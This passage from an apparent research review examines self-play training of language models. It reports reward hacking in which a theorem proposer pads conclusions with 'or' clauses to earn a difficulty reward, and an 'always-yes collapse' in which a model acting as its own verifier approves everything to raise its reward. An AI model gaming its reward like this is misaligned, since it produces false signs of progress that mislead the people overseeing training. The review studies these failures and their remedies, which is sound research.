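Without the guide, the proposer's reward depends only on the solve rate. This made little visible difference to its theorems until around 4 million attempts, when more and more of them began to have conclusions made of several clauses joined by "or". Such theorems eventually made up over 80% of the total, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. In the full system, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

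By joining clauses with "or", a proposer rewarded for difficulty can lower the solve rate without much risk of reducing it to zero, and without any new mathematics. The whole statement is true if any one clause is true, so adding clauses can never make a provable theorem unprovable. But the solver has to find a clause it can prove, and it can waste attempts on clauses that are false or very hard.

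This is ordinary reward hacking. The reward is meant to produce theorems that help with the targets, but the proposer learned to earn it in a way that does not serve that purpose. The version without a guide gave the solver more provable theorems to train on than the full system did, yet it proved fewer targets. The number of usable tasks and the proposer's rising reward would therefore have been misleading measures of progress.

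Milder forms of the problem had appeared before. Zhao and colleagues found that their proposer wrote more convoluted programs than the tasks required, and Dong and Ma added their length filter for the same reason. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, point to an earlier prover, Minimo, whose proposer produced longer theorems instead of deeper ones. The long run shows that the problem can become more severe, and that it can start so late that a run half as long would have ended before it appeared.

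The loss in solved targets was small. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 points, or about 53 targets, and each has an uncertainty of roughly 1.1 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The full system was ahead at every point in training, which is some evidence that the difference is real. However, the cumulative solve rate never falls, so an early lead tends to last whatever its cause.

The fitted ceilings may also understate the harm. The proposer's theorems deteriorated only after about 4 million attempts, so many of the fitted points come from earlier, when the two versions were producing similar theorems. The evidence is thus very strong that the guide prevents degenerate tasks, but much weaker that it raises the final score.

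### Targets matter more than the guide

In another version, the proposer saw no targets and was always asked for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. Its reward again depended only on the solve rate. It learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

This version also lacks the guide, so comparing it with the version that lacks only the guide isolates the effect of the targets. Showing the proposer what the solver could not yet prove raised the ceiling from roughly the baseline's level, 60% or 63%, to 65.5%. The guide added 1.6 points, so the targets account for most of the gain with either baseline figure.

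The result raises doubts about choosing tasks only by difficulty, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero do. Their solvers did improve on problems written by people, but they started from general models with much more to learn about reasoning and answer formats. Bailey and colleagues started from a specialist model that DeepSeek had already trained extensively on Lean. Such a model seems to gain little from another theorem of the right difficulty unless it is relevant to something the model needs to prove. The experiment can't show whether the random theorems helped with other mathematics, because it measured performance only on the targets.

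### A frozen proposer runs out

If training eventually makes the proposer worse, one remedy is to keep it fixed. When AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, works on a hard problem, it uses a fixed Gemini model to write related theorems. Bailey and colleagues tried the same with the original DeepSeek model as proposer. They still gave it the targets, so it could write relevant theorems, and the system beat the baseline. But the number of theorems suitable for training dropped as the run went on, because the solver learned to prove nearly everything the proposer was likely to write. After that, the system was doing little more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

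The version with no guide produced many "or" clauses, but training the proposer on that flawed reward still worked better than freezing it.

By contrast, training the proposer or updating the tests made little difference in the shorter Absolute Zero and Code-A1 runs. Run length may explain part of the difference, since a fixed source of tasks takes time to run out. Also, the untrained proposer in Absolute Zero still changed along with the solver, while the proposer here never changed.

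### When the solver loses variety

The proposer's reward also depends on how the solver trains. Bailey and colleagues kept the guide and the targets but replaced REINFORCE<sup>1/2</sup> with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of its group. The fitted ceiling was then essentially the same as with CISPO on the targets alone, so self-play had contributed nothing.

The cause was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and a model with very low entropy writes almost the same thing every time. Suppose there are two plausible ways to begin proving a theorem, and only one works. A solver that picks the right one a quarter of the time will succeed, on average, in two of eight attempts, and the proposer gets a difficulty score of 0.75. After a collapse, the solver begins the same way in all eight attempts,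 so it succeeds every time or fails every time. The difficulty score is zero in both cases.

The theorem has not changed and may still be useful. But when almost every theorem has a solve rate of 0 or 1, the proposer cannot learn which are better. Solve rates in the CISPO run clustered at those two values, and the proposer's reward did not improve. The solver then had no useful new theorems to train on.

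The two training methods treat a nearly mastered problem differently. If seven of eight attempts succeed, a group comparison gives the one failure a large negative advantage and pushes the solver further toward certainty. REINFORCE<sup>1/2</sup> drops the problem because the solver already succeeds more than half the time. It also gives failed proofs no training signal, apart from a penalty for very long ones.

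When Bailey and colleagues used REINFORCE<sup>1/2</sup> on the targets alone, the solver's entropy declined slowly, but in the full system it remained stable. They suggest that a steady supply of new theorems keeps the solver's output varied, and that this variety makes the proposer's reward easier to learn from. They don't rule out group comparisons for self-play, but expect them to need an extra reward for variety or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

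Many of the other self-play systems train their solvers with GRPO or a similar algorithm. R-Zero should be subject to the same effect, since its proposer gets no reward when all the solver's answers agree. The CISPO experiment doesn't show that this effect ended R-Zero's gains, and R-Zero's runs were far shorter.

### How much of the guidance came from people

Bailey and colleagues' central hypothesis is that language models can judge whether a smaller problem is useful for solving a larger one. The guide's success is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the researchers wrote its instructions after doing a long test run, reading the resulting theorems, and noting their faults, which they then told the guide to penalize. They report that the details of these instructions greatly affected the theorems.

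The final instructions describe the failure explicitly. They define the two highest levels of complexity largely by the number of unrelated "or" clauses, and both levels reduce the score to zero. A short program that counted these clauses might have prevented the same collapse. Bailey and colleagues did not test such a rule, or a guide that rated only relevance, so it is unclear how much the model's judgement of mathematical usefulness contributed.

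DeepSeek's model had become so specialised in Lean that it followed the guide's required answer format only 54.7% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised this to over 99%. The examples were meant to teach the format, but they also contained GPT-4.1 mini's ratings, so the guide may have learned to rate partly as that model does.

The guide does not change, so training can't corrupt it along with the proposer. But a proposer that trains against a fixed guide for long enough may find theorems that the guide overrates. The guide's average score stayed high throughout the run, which is reassuring only if the scores are reliable. The independent measures, the length of the conclusions and the share with "or" clauses, show no sign that the proposer exploited the guide, but they would miss a new fault that the researchers had not thought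 to count.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They propose training the guide too, so that it gives high scores to theorems whose targets the solver proved soon afterwards.

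## How proposed tasks go wrong and what prevents it

The six systems described so far differ in who writes the tasks and what decides the answers. Those two choices largely determine which faults can enter the training set.

| System | Who writes the task | What fixes the right answer | Is the proposer trained? | Human material beyond pretraining and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | The model that also solves it | A Python interpreter | Yes | One optional starting program |
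| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | The solver's majority vote | Yes | None |
| Self-challenging agents | The original model | A checking function written with the task | No | Tools, databases and a worked example |
| CURE | People; the model adds unit tests | Tests supplied with each problem | Only the tester | 4,500 problems with tests |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model that also repairs the bug | The project's own tests | Yes | Software projects with their code, tests and history |
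| Self-Guided Self-Play | A second copy of the model | Lean's proof checker | Yes | 3,323 target theorems |

R-Zero uses the least human-produced material and has the least reliable answer key. The systems with more reliable answers restrict the form of their tasks, use human-produced material, or both.

### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | What the solve rate looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | A program that calls an earlier one and returns its result unchanged | Close to 100% |
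| Unsolvable or ambiguous | A request to return a thermostat that never identifies the customer; a count of the even numbers "between 10 and 20" | 0% if the task is impossible, anything if it is ambiguous |
| Repetitive | The same algebra problem with new names and numbers | Anything, though it rises if the solver learns the pattern |
| Needlessly complicated | A theorem padded with unrelated "or" clauses | Anything |
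| Wrongly checked | A function that accepts an exchange for the wrong water bottle | Anything, because the measured rate is itself wrong |

A proposer's tasks can drift toward any of these faults during training, but the solve rate clearly reveals only tasks that are too easy or impossible.

### What a reward for difficulty can detect

Suppose the solver attempts a task eight times. The Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards the proposer according to how many answers are right, and R-Zero according to how many match the most common answer. (R-Zero normally collects ten answers, and its penalty for similar questions is left out here.) Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, introduced another rule for a system whose proposer writes questions from documents. If *s* is the solve rate, their reward for a valid question is

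$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(s(1-s)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

| Right or matching answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Agreement is never zero, because the most common answer always matches itself. If all eight answers differ, R-Zero's formula still gives 0.25, the same as when seven of the eight match. A question too garbled to answer consistently can therefore score the same as one that is slightly too easy.

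Liu and colleagues tested several rules for rewarding proposed tasks in their system, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 35.8 before training. The average rose to 40.7 with the Absolute Zero rule, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. A simple threshold, which rewarded any task the solver got right sometimes but not always, raised it to 41.4.

This may be partly because the training algorithm is a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. When one of eight attempts succeeds, the sizes of the advantages add up to 1.75, compared with 4 when half succeed. The tasks that the Absolute Zero rule rewards most would then change the solver least. But the comparison of reward rules covers one model and gives one score per rule. In Self-play SWE-RL, a flat reward for any valid bug also worked almost as well as one based on the solve rate.

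No rule of this kind can separate a useful task from a convoluted one of equal difficulty. Take two tasks, one asking how many ways coins of 1, 2 and 5 can make 12, and the other asking for the sum of forty numbers scattered across ten pointless functions. Suppose the solver has the same probability *q* of getting either right, and its attempts are independent. For any reward *f* that depends only on the number of successes *k* in *n* attempts, the expected reward is

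$$E = \sum_{k=0}^{n} f\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)\binom{n}{k}q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$$

The reward in this formula depends on the task only through *q*, so the two tasks receive the same average reward for any *f*. Making more attempts gives a more precise estimate of *q* but doesn't show what made the task hard. GRPO's advantages depend on the same successes and failures, so they don't distinguish the tasks either.

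A proposer rewarded only for difficulty can drift toward cluttered tasks, because adding clutter is usually easier than finding a new idea. To prevent this, a system has to examine the task itself, as Self-Guided Self-Play does with its guide and STP does with its length filter. Rewarding difficulty alone doesn't discourage repetition either, since a reworded question of the right difficulty earns the same reward as a new one.

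### R-Diverse compares methods instead of wording

R-Zero's penalty for similar questions fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied, but other measures showed increasing repetition. Li and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the fact that, as described earlier, the penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within a batch.

Comparing the wording of questions doesn't show when two questions need the same method. Suppose one question is to find how many chickens and how many rabbits are on a farm, given 35 heads and 94 legs. Another is to find how many motorcycles and how many cars are in a car park, given 35 vehicles and 94 wheels. Both reduce to *x* + *y* = 35 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 94.

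To compare methods, R-Diverse has Qwen2.5-Coder-7B translate each question into a Python function that solves it, with neutral variable names. Another model turns the function into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. The system stores the embeddings of accepted questions from all earlier iterations, so that it can also penalise repetition between iterations. If *m* is a new question's similarity to the closest stored one and *a* its average similarity to all of them, the added penalty is

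$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-0.5)+\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,a-0.25)$$

A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 loses 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, half of R-Diverse's maximum difficulty reward of 0.5. The average matters because a question can differ from every earlier one and still belong to an overused topic.

GPT-4o judged 59% of R-Diverse's questions to be duplicates of previous ones early on and 53% later, by which time R-Zero's share had risen to 84%. These shares are high partly because GPT-4o was instructed to count any two questions that need the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, so the difference between the systems is more informative than either system's share.

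Both parts of the remedy helped. After five iterations, the 4B model scored 52.59 in mathematics with both parts, 49.62 without the stored history, and 50.50 without the comparison of methods. Both reduced versions still scored far above R-Zero at the same stage. The difficulty also stayed steady despite the extra variety, as the current solver answered between 47% and 50.5% of each new set correctly, judged against reference answers from GPT-4o.

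An iteration took about 6 hours, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero. Li and colleagues had also reorganised the training pipeline, so the shorter time does not show that the penalty adds no time. The larger drawback is that the method depends on other models, one of which has more parameters than the 4B solver. The method also works only for questions whose solution can be written as code.

It also does not detect faulty questions, because the translator is instructed to guess what an unclear question means. One example in the instructions is a question that asks for a velocity given a distance of 100, a voltage of 20 volts and a time of 20. The translation ignores the voltage and divides the distance by the time.

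### Vocabulary dropout blocks fixed templates

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) restricted the tokens the proposer can use rather than changing its reward. Before each batch, the system picks a new random 15% or 25% of the model's vocabulary and sets the probability of those tokens to zero. Tokens needed for the required format are exempt. If a frequently used opening is unavailable, the proposer has to phrase the question differently. The mask applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes questions for the solver.

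The test system follows R-Zero, except that the solver trains on the answer the proposer stated instead of the majority vote. Without masking, the solver's average agreement jumped between the first and second iterations, from 0.50 to 0.86 in the 4B run and from 0.71 to 0.92 in the 8B run, so the proposer's questions had become too easy. The reward should have discouraged this, since questions with agreement above 0.7 earned nothing. By the fifth iteration, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions were in the rewarded range.

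Two common measures of variety hardly changed during this collapse. One compares wording and the other counts questions unlike any earlier one. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, did show the stagnation. With a quarter of the vocabulary masked, the score was about 15 kinds higher at both model sizes, and 17.6% of the 8B proposer's questions were in the rewarded range.

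These are the solvers' averages on six sets of mathematics problems after five iterations:

| Model | Untrained | No masking | 15% masked | 25% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The stronger mask raised the 8B model's score by 4.4 points but lowered the 4B model's. More than four fifths of the 8B gain came from AMC and AIME problems. Each figure averages three runs, but the unmasked AMC score of 40.8 has a standard error of 7.7 points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The unmasked 8B run had also barely improved on the untrained model, which made it an easy baseline to beat.

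A further experiment gives some independent support for masking. Dineen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini solve the last set of questions from each 8B run and kept the questions where its answer matched the proposer's. They then trained a fresh 4B model on each filtered set. Training on the masked proposer's questions gave an average score of 41.3 across seven tests, compared with 38.2 for the unmasked proposer's.

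Masking needs no extra computation, but it makes the questions less sound. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the final questions in the rewarded range:

| Proposer | Questions in range | Ill-posed | Stated answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no masking | 946 | 10% | 275 |
| 4B, 25% masked | 1,222 | 24% | 269 |
| 8B, no masking | 510 | 9% | 163 |
| 8B, 25% masked | 1,408 | 21% | 325 |

The share of ill-posed questions more than doubled at both model sizes. At 8B, the total number of questions grew enough that the number with a correct answer still doubled, but at 4B that number did not increase.

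The masked questions were also longer, but not necessarily better. In one printed example, a customer buys a kilo each of apples and bananas on Monday and two kilos of each on Tuesday, at 2 and 3 dollars a kilo, and the solver only has to find the total. Another includes the irrelevant detail that a cookie sale will support a kindergarten programme.

The method also failed when the proposer and solver differed in size. With an 8B proposer and a 4B solver, masking lowered the average by 1.4 points.

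### Prism rewards neglected topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured how much of mathematics a proposer's questions cover. The method, Prism, published in March, starts with about 12,500 problems from the MATH collection. An embedding model represents each problem by its meaning, and an algorithm groups the problems into 128 clusters that roughly correspond to topics. The system assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count for each cluster across iterations.

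The proposer's reward is the product of two factors. The first depends on agreement *p* and peaks at 0.75:

$$R = \left(1-\frac{|p-0.75|}{0.4}\right)\left(1+5e^{-n/\bar n}\right)$$

Here *n* is the count for the question's cluster and *n̄* is the average count. Questions with agreement below 0.5 or above 0.9 get no reward. The second factor is close to 6 for a topic the proposer has rarely covered, about 2.8 for one with an average count, and about 1 for a heavily covered one. A question with 50% agreement on a rarely covered topic gets a reward of about 0.375 × 6 = 2.25, more than a question of ideal difficulty on a heavily covered topic.

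| Proposer, from Qwen3-4B-Base | Clusters used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

Training with R-Zero made the questions less varied than at the start. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about when one polynomial divides another. The measurement somewhat favours Prism, because its reward uses the same clusters and embedding model. Mishra recommends checking the result with other measures.

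The evidence for better solvers is weaker. Prism outscored R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests, by 2.6 points on average. Mishra says the R-Zero scores came from a new run under identical conditions, but five of the seven match, to two decimal places, the scores Li and colleagues list for R-Zero. The average of all seven, 49.93, also matches the current R-Zero paper. A new run would almost certainly have given different numbers, so Mishra probably compared Prism, which ran for four iterations, with published R-Zero results after three.

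In the ablation on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the topic reward alone raised the score from 79.60 to 80.46. Prism also restarts the proposer from the latest solver in each iteration. This change alone lowered the score to 79.12, but both changes together raised it to 81.02. With a weight of 1 or 8 instead of the formula's 5, the score fell below R-Zero's.

These differences amount to a few of the 500 problems. The scores are also puzzling, because one answer per problem can produce only multiples of 0.2%.

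Sorting the questions adds 2.4 minutes to an iteration of 145 minutes, or 1.7%. Because human-written problems define the topics, the model earns no reward for discovering a kind of mathematics that the MATH collection lacks.

Using different measures, Li, Dineen, Mishra and their colleagues all found that R-Zero's own penalty fails to prevent repetition. Their scores do not show which remedy is best, because the test sets, the R-Zero baselines and the number of iterations differ.

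### Questions written from documents

SPICE gives the proposer new material, whereas the other three remedies vary the tasks it draws from what it already knows. The proposer receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, writes a question, and takes the answer from the passage. The same model acts as the solver but sees only the question, so the proposer has knowledge that the solver may lack.

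In one example, the passage lists the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. After 50 training steps, the proposer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which tests only memory. After 480 steps, it generated one about the distance from an alien planet to its star, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The solver could work this out with ratios, but the star is the size of the Sun, and the correct option, 149,600,000 km, is the real distance from the Earth to the Sun. A solver that recognised the number could choose it without calculating.

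The proposer and the solver both developed during training. A solver frozen at step 200 answered 55% of the questions the proposer wrote at that step, but only 35% of those it wrote at the end of the run, at step 640. The solver's success rate against a proposer frozen at step 200 rose from 55% to 85%.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without the documents. Its average score rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with them and to 40.7 without them, so training without documents produced about 60% of the gain. (The main results list 44.9 for the full system.) Removing the documents takes away both a source of new subjects and the source of the answers, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

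The solver improved mostly in the subjects it practised, so the choice of documents had a large effect. With mathematical documents alone, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning tests, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone.

Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero and the Absolute Zero Reasoner themselves. The averages cover seven mathematics tests and four general ones:

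| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE leads R-Zero by between 2.4 and 5.4 points, but in 19 of the 44 individual results, its score equals the best score among the other models to the decimal place. For OctoThinker-8B, this happens on seven of eleven tests, and the matching scores come from three different competitors. A few ties are normal on small tests, but this many are hard to explain by chance, so the lead needs independent replication.

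A document does not guarantee a correct answer key either. The system compares the solver's answer with the one the proposer extracted, so if the proposer misreads the passage, or the passage is wrong, the answer key will be wrong too. A question can also depend on details that appear only in the document. If the solver always fails such a question, the reward is almost zero, but if the question is multiple-choice with four options, the solver can sometimes succeed by guessing.

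### When the verifier learns too

For many tasks, such as following a detailed writing instruction, no program can check whether an answer is good. A language model can act as the verifier instead, but it may need to improve along with the solver.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when one model both wrote and judged the responses. The method breaks each instruction into a checklist. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. With a separate verifier, this reward raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points.

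When the same model served as both solver and verifier without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The model could raise its reward by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often as verifier, and training reinforced the "yes" answers. Dash and colleagues call the end point "always-yes collapse". If every response passes every item, all rewards are equal and the solver can learn nothing more from comparing its attempts. Rewarding a unit tester for agreeing with a coder carries a similar risk.

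A longer checklist would not correct a verifier's general tendency to approve, because that tendency affects every judgement and averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging does reduce random variation. If the verifier's errors are independent, the average of ten yes-or-no judgements has a variance of at most 0.025, compared with up to 0.25 for a single judgement.

Dash and colleagues added two safeguards. They also train the model as a verifier on labelled examples and on examples from earlier in the run, and they add a penalty that discourages it from accepting every item. They report that together these reduce reward inflation. However, the labelled examples come from outside the model. The prompts come from a dataset, so the experiment does not include a proposer that could search for tasks the verifier misjudges.

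*J-Zero* trains a separate judge alongside the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one is assumed in advance to be better, and never from its own scores. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver has been trained to answer questions. In the other, a combined answer ranks above the solver's direct answer. To produce the combined answer, the proposer splits the question into parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer puts the results together.

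The judge gets no reward for giving high scores, so it has no direct incentive to approve everything. The assumed order can still be wrong, for example when a combined answer contains contradictions. If combined answers are usually longer, the judge could also learn to prefer longer answers.

J-Zero gives the proposer a higher reward when the solver's average score is lower, so an impossible question can receive a very high reward, as Alice's hardest tasks did. A later step limits the harm by training the solver only on the questions with the widest spread of scores.

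J-Zero reports that its method beat existing ones by an average of 4.2 points on tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended tests, and that it kept improving for at least ten iterations. Its judge started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that was already trained to score answers. The "zero data" in the paper's title does not count the data used to train that model.

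### Which remedy answers which fault

| Fault | Remedy with the best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | Little or no reward when the solver always succeeds | The unmasked R-Zero proposer still drifted toward easy questions |
| Unsolvable | No reward when the solver always fails, with an independent verifier | Also discards tasks that are only too hard for now |
| Ambiguous | None that is well tested | See below |
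| Repetitive | A record of earlier tasks, compared by method or topic | Tests cover 4B and 8B models for up to five iterations |
| Needlessly complicated | A guide that judges the task itself | One long run, with a gain in score that could be due to chance |
| Wrongly checked | An interpreter or proof checker | Restricts the tasks to code or formal mathematics |

Ambiguity is the hardest fault to remove from tasks in ordinary language. R-Zero's vote can give an ambiguous question the highest reward, and vocabulary dropout increased the share of ill-posed questions. R-Diverse translates questions into code, which hides the ambiguity by choosing one reading. Taking the answer from a document doesn't ensure that the question has only one answer. Formal languages avoid much of the ambiguity in checking an answer, but a precise statement can still fail to express what its author meant.

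One possible remedy is to have a stronger model solve each question independently and discard those where its answer differs from the key. When Dineen and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, only 20% to 31% of the questions remained. They compared the filtered sets with one another but did not train a comparable model on the unfiltered questions, so the experiment does not show how much the filter helped. A question may also be ambiguous even when the two models agree, because both may have chosen the same reading. Reflection used an agent to look for instructions with several reasonable solutions, but it checked tasks for an ordinary training run, not a self-play loop where the proposer could adapt to the check.

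## Whether the gains continue

The claim that self-play improves a model can mean that the model scores higher on tests, that it solves problems it could not solve before, or that it keeps improving with more training. A model can raise its score just by becoming more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. And if a run ends while scores are still rising, nobody knows how much further they would have gone. The developers of the six main systems offer different evidence on each claim:

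| System | Main run | Scores on human-written tests | Newly solved problems | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | 500 steps in the published settings | Rose | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| R-Zero | 3 iterations | Rose | No direct evidence | Scores peaked, then fell |
| Self-challenging agents | 1 round | Rose | Pass@4 rose from 27.9% to 41.3% | No direct evidence |
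| CURE | 350 steps (7B and 14B) | Rose | Best-of-16 accuracy rose, partly because the tests improved | No direct evidence |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 150 steps | Rose | No direct evidence | Training became unstable |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Over 200 rounds | Counted proofs of its own targets instead | Proved targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had not | Gains slowed toward a fitted ceiling |

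The run lengths are not comparable, because a "step" or "round" means something different in each system.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models, task generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. They recommend separately evaluating the model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its tasks.

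### How much depends on Qwen

Many of the reported gains come from Qwen models, which complicates their interpretation. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that some Qwen models scored higher after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were uninformative. Such rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, so training must have brought out something the model had already learned. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, cite research from 2025 and 2026 for a similar concern, that trained models may rely on memorised knowledge instead of reasoning. (This is not the group that developed SPICE.)

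A higher score on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the self-set tasks taught it anything. A direct control would train the same model on the same tasks with random rewards, but none of the ablations in the earlier sections did this. Results from other model families help to fill the gap:

| System | Starting model | Result | Gains on Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 points overall | +5.7 to +13.2 |
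| R-Zero | OctoThinker-3B and 8B | +2.7 and +2.1 in mathematics | +6.5 and +5.5 |
| SPICE | OctoThinker-3B and 8B | +10.5 and +11.9 overall | +9.1 and +5.7 |
| Self-challenging agents | Llama-3.1-8B | Average success rose from 12.0% to 23.5% | Not applicable |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Code World Model, 32B | +10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified | Not applicable |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | More targets proved than with ordinary reinforcement learning | Not applicable |

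Self-play can therefore help models outside the Qwen family. But the Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero, which use the least human material, gained much less on models derived from Llama. Those models also started with lower scores, so the difference may reflect general ability rather than something specific to Qwen. SPICE shows the opposite pattern, but its scores need independent replication, as explained earlier. The results reported earlier for CURE, Code-A1, R-Diverse, vocabulary dropout, Prism and SWE-growth all come from Qwen models.

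### What many attempts reveal

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, which appeared in October 2025, Chae, Alam and Rastogi tested whether Absolute Zero training lets a model solve new problems. They compared the 3B and 7B coder models with the Qwen models they started from, on AIME and two sets of short programming problems. To estimate pass@k for a problem, a researcher generates *n* answers, counts the *c* correct ones and computes

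$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@*k* is the chance that *k* answers drawn at random from the *n* generated include a correct one. The self-play models did better than the base models at small *k*. The base models did better at large *k*, but that difference was not statistically significant.

To see how two such curves can cross, suppose a test has one easier and one harder problem. Before training, a model solves the easier problem on 20% of its attempts and the harder one on 2%. After training, it solves the easier one on 80% and the harder one on 0.2%.

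| Attempts per problem | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 51% |
| 100 | 93% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 93% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it has become a tenth as likely to solve the harder problem on any one attempt. If the curves met without crossing, training would only have reduced the number of attempts needed to solve the same share of problems. If the trained model stayed ahead at every *k*, it would be solving problems that the base model could not solve in *k* attempts.

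Chae and colleagues found no sign that the model could solve new problems after self-play, but their measurements don't establish that it lost the ability to solve any either. The researchers suggest that self-play preserves the base model's abilities better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because the tasks are more varied. They base that comparison on earlier RLVR research because their own pass@k tests covered only self-play and base models. When *k* is large, a model can also score by guessing, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

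They add a mathematical argument that the base model limits what self-play can achieve. If a model trains only on its own answers, each update reweights them:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}$$

Here *π<sub>t</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to task *x* after *t* updates, *w<sub>t</sub>* is a weight that depends on the reward, and *Z<sub>t</sub>* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an answer starts with a probability of zero, no weight can raise it, and inventing new tasks doesn't change this for the solver.

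The strict version of this argument rules out very little, because a language model's output layer normally gives every possible next word a probability above zero. Chae and colleagues therefore also consider answers whose probability is merely tiny. One update can multiply the combined probability of these answers by at most some constant, and the researchers conclude that this probability stays negligible. But if the constant were 1.1, a hundred updates could multiply the probability by nearly 14,000. The formula also treats each task separately, whereas practice on one task changes how a neural network answers others. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far self-play can improve a model.

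The limit also has exceptions, including deliberate exploration, training data from another source (such as SWE-growth's teacher demonstrations), and changes to the model's size or tools.

Self-Guided Self-Play provides the best evidence of newly solved problems. It proved some targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had not, but it also made twice as many attempts.

### Harder questions and less variety

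Chae and colleagues also tracked how the proposer's questions changed. They took 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and had the trained 7B model and its base model answer each one eight times. Solve rates were lower on questions from later stages. Since the same two models answered every question, the later questions must have been harder, though not necessarily better. The trained model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the base model did.

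The model's entropy fell during training, at a rate that depended on the model's size and the setup. In the 3B model, entropy stayed higher when the proposer was frozen. The researchers think that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model. The proposer's outputs stayed more varied than the solver's. In Bailey and colleagues' CISPO run, a collapse in entropy left the proposer without a useful reward.

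In another run, Chae and colleagues gave the proposer its highest reward for tasks with a 50% solve rate, as R-Zero does. This hardly affected entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. In SPICE, however, R-Zero's rule scored almost three points higher than the Absolute Zero rule. The best reward seems to depend on the rest of the system, including the algorithm that uses it.

Training left about 45.7% of the 7B self-play model's parameters unchanged, a smaller share than in models trained with ordinary RLVR but a larger one than in models trained by imitation. The researchers suggest that the self-play model falls in between because it invents tasks as well as solving them. However, they used published models, so differences in training length or settings could also explain the result.

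They conclude that the proposer is the critical component, but their experiments don't measure how much it contributes to test scores. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, it contributed little.

### Six methods over fifteen rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, published longer runs of six methods in September 2026. Two of the methods, STaR and SPIN, are older forms of self-training. All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the scores are for mathematics:

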